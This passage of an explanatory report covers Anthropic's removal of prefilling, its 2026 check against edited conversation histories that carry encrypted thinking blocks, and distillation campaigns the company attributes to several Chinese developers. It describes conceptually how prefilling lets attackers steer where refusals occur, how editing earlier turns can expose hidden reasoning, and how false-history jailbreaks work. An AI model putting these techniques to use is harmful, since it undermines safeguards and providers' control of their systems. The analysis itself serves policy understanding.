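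The timing makes it less likely that Anthropic ended prefilling in direct response to the study. OpenAI changed its API about three months after researchers privately reported the final-layer attack, and Google restricted fine-tuning settings within five months of a report. Anthropic took 22 months, during which it extended prefilling to tools and released several models that accepted it. By February 2026 it had retired five of the six models in the study. It also kept prefilling on Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. A company fixing an urgent vulnerability would be unlikely to do that, although removing prefilling from those models would have broken customers' software without warning.

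The growing use of reasoning could be a third explanation, because an answer that the customer has started may not fit what the model's hidden reasoning concludes. Anthropic announced the loss of prefilling on Opus 4.6 alongside changes to how the model reasons. Its release notes for Fable 5, which always has reasoning available, cover reasoning and the loss of prefilling in the same item. Reasoning may have made prefilling awkward to support, but it cannot explain the whole restriction. Customers can switch reasoning off on Claude Opus 5 at all but the two highest effort levels, and Anthropic still does not allow prefilling when they do.

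Anthropic's guidance to developers does not connect the removal of prefilling to an attack or to abuse, and Andriushchenko and colleagues do not claim to have caused it. On that evidence, the change is unexplained. Safety is a more plausible motive here than for the sampling settings, because prefilling gave an attacker direct control over the part of a reply where refusals happen. Anthropic may also have wanted to remove prefilling for some time and waited until it could offer customers a replacement.

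## Anthropic's check on edited conversations (2026)

In September 2026, Anthropic began checking whether customers had edited a conversation before sending it back. *Preserved thinking*, its support page for API customers, gives the purpose as protection against distillation. Anthropic never tied its earlier decision to end prefilling to an attack.

### What a thinking block is for

Like OpenAI's reasoning models, recent Claude models reason before they answer. The API returns this reasoning in a thinking block before the answer. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, the block's text field contains at most a summary written by a different model. On the newest models, this field is empty unless the customer asks for the summary. A second field, the signature, contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. Customers pay the output price for all of the reasoning but cannot read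 it.

Customers have to send the thinking block back because the API normally keeps no record of the conversation. Suppose a programmer asks Claude to fix a failing test. Claude reasons about the likely causes, asks to read a file, and stops, because only the customer's software can fetch the file. The software sends a new request with the conversation so far, the thinking block and the file. Anthropic's servers decrypt the block so Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Without the block, Claude would have the file but not its reasons for requesting it. Customers must return the blocks during a task like this, but Anthropic only recommends it between ordinary turns.

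### What the API compares

Anthropic says that a customer could get Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. It calls such edits a "common and publicly documented technique" for large-scale distillation.

When a request includes a thinking block, the API now checks that the system prompt (the customer's standing instructions), the list of tools and every earlier message match the conversation that produced the block. Customers can still add messages at the end or change other settings, such as the maximum length of a reply. Rewording or deleting an earlier message invalidates every thinking block after it. Each block also records the one before it, so customers can remove blocks from the start of a conversation but not from the middle.

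By default, the API rejects a request that fails the check. Customers can instead have it drop the first invalid block and all later ones, and Claude then answers without that reasoning. Anthropic does not charge for dropped blocks, but it warns that dropping them can significantly increase output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap.

Claude Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens, so redoing 30,000 tokens of lost reasoning would cost $1.50. Dropping a reasoning block also prevents the API from reusing its stored copy of the conversation from that point on. If another 100,000 tokens followed the block, processing them again at the ordinary input price would cost $1, compared with 2.5 cents to read them from storage. Software that edits the system prompt before every request would lose Claude's earlier reasoning every time.

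Anthropic describes this restriction as a response to a documented technique but does not say who documented it, so the statement does not link the check to any particular publication. The company's developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, gives a broader purpose, which is to stop anyone from reusing reasoning produced under one set of instructions with another set that might be adversarial.

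### From new accounts to all accounts

Anthropic had been restricting access to Claude's reasoning for more than a year. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, could show customers its reasoning step by step. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 that May, it began returning a summary by default and encrypting the full version. AWS's guide to the feature, *Extended thinking*, says summaries keep the benefits of the reasoning "while preventing misuse".

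Customers could still ask Claude to write out its reasoning as part of the answer. In June 2026, with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a refusal category called "reasoning_extraction" for requests it blocks under its ban on reverse engineering and copying outputs. The check on edited conversations followed in September.

| Launch date (2026) | Model | Accounts subject to the check | Can unrelated accounts use its thinking blocks? |
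|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | New accounts | Yes |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | New accounts | Yes |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | New accounts | No |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | New accounts | No |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All accounts | No |

New accounts are those dating from 31 August 2026 or later, including accounts on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic started with these because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there, which makes sense if distillers replace the accounts they lose to bans. This also spared established customers, who were more likely to have software that depended on editing. But a distiller with an older account could still edit conversations on the four models released in September and October, and models from before September do not have the check.

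Anthropic had said in its September guide that later models would apply the check to everyone, so customers with older accounts had about ten weeks to prepare for Fable 5.2. From 14 September, they could also have the API report edits that would fail the check, without blocking the request.

The restriction on unrelated accounts also protects customers who share or leak a transcript. The transcript's encrypted thinking blocks can contain private information that nobody would notice, and outsiders can no longer use those blocks to expose the reasoning. Anthropic adds that the rule makes it harder for distillers to move harvested transcripts to new accounts after a ban. The API drops blocks from unrelated accounts without returning an error. Accounts within one parent organisation can still use each other's blocks.

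### The campaigns Anthropic describes

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax generating over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot's activity is the most relevant to the later check because Anthropic said Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

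By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report. These exchanges peaked at nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account. A busy business application could send that many, so volume alone would not identify such an account. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of more than 23 million exchanges over the same months. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic said Moonshot had secretly passed its own customers' questions to Claude and kept the reasoning as training data.

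All of these figures come from Anthropic. It identified MiniMax from request metadata, infrastructure and the timing of the company's product launches, but outsiders would need Anthropic's logs to check the attribution. The totals do not show how many exchanges involved edited conversations. Anthropic also accused Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, of distilling Claude for its GLM-5.3 model. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

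Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to the February accusations, focuses on how much the copying helped. This cannot be determined from a count of exchanges, which doesn't show how good the Chinese models would have been without them.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted by about 90 to 99%. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French summary of the announcement, notes that nobody has independently audited the result and distillers may have moved to other providers.

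The reduction also cannot be credited to the check alone, because Anthropic had combined it with two classifiers that look for extraction attempts, limits on which models can read a thinking block, and faster bans on networks of linked accounts. At the time of the announcement, the check still covered only new accounts. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller.

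### What honest customers had to change

Many legitimate programs edit their conversation history, especially agents that work through long tasks. Anthropic thinks the most common cause of problems is compaction, in which the software summarises the older part of a conversation to save space. Customers who replace the whole conversation with a summary are unaffected, because they send back no thinking blocks. Problems arise for customers who summarise the old turns but keep the recent ones word for word, because the recent thinking blocks then follow a changed history.

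| What the customer's software did | What Anthropic offers instead |
|---|---|
| Summarised old turns and kept recent ones intact | Compaction on Anthropic's servers, or removing the thinking blocks from the recent turns |
| Updated the system prompt for each request, for example with the current time | A fixed system prompt, with changes added as later system messages |
| Inserted a reminder for one turn and then deleted it | A reminder that expires but stays in the history at no token cost |
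| Added or removed tools during a task | A full list of tools at the start, which later messages make available or withdraw |
| Linked to an image that changes, such as the latest screenshot | A copy of each image uploaded to Anthropic |

The replacements cover most ordinary needs, and keeping the history unchanged lets the API reuse stored text more often, which lowers costs. But several of the replacements were still in beta when the check began. Anthropic did not add a form of compaction that customers can trigger themselves, and that can keep recent turns and their thinking intact, until 14 September, two weeks after it started rejecting edited histories on new accounts. Customers cannot delete single turns from the middle of a conversation in their own software without losing the later reasoning. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, did not need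 to change anything.

The classifiers affect honest customers differently, by refusing requests that only look like extraction. Anthropic puts their false-positive rate below 0.1%. Since 24 September it has charged for "reasoning_extraction" refusals even when Claude has not written anything. Distillers therefore pay for repeated attempts, but honest customers also pay when they are wrongly refused, and a 100,000-token request to Fable 5.1 could cost them up to $1.

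### Protecting the model and preventing misuse

Distillation can harm a company without endangering anyone. For example, a competitor that copies Claude's skill with spreadsheets takes business from Anthropic, but the copy is no more dangerous than any other spreadsheet program. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method but objects to rivals using it without permission.

Anthropic argues that the commercial and safety concerns are linked because a distilled model can acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards. A developer that collects Claude's best answers has little reason to collect refusals. Qi and colleagues' results with ordinary training data make this plausible. Anthropic says that distilled models have in practice lacked safeguards proportionate to their abilities, and gives Zhipu's copying of cyber capabilities from leading American models as an example.

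The safety argument depends on two weak assumptions. The first is that distillation gives these developers dangerous abilities they would not soon have had anyway, which is the question Interconnects raised. The second is that they will not add adequate safeguards of their own. If a developer did, Anthropic's terms would still forbid the copying, but mostly for commercial reasons.

The check's design suggests that Anthropic's immediate concern was keeping Claude's reasoning secret. The API compares histories only when a request contains a thinking block, so customers can still send an invented conversation without one. The check therefore does not stop the false-history attacks that Anthropic tested on Opus 4.6. Any safety benefit must come from keeping abilities out of other companies' models rather than from making Claude harder to jailbreak.

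Anthropic has also used its safeguards to enforce its ban on using Claude to develop competing models. For Fable 5, it announced measures that would quietly make Claude less effective at such work, affecting an estimated 0.03% of traffic. It argued that this would avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who quoted the announcement, believed it was the first time Anthropic had disclosed such silent interventions. The check on edited conversations is easier for honest customers to deal with than these silent measures, because its error message identifies the first invalid block and usually what changed.
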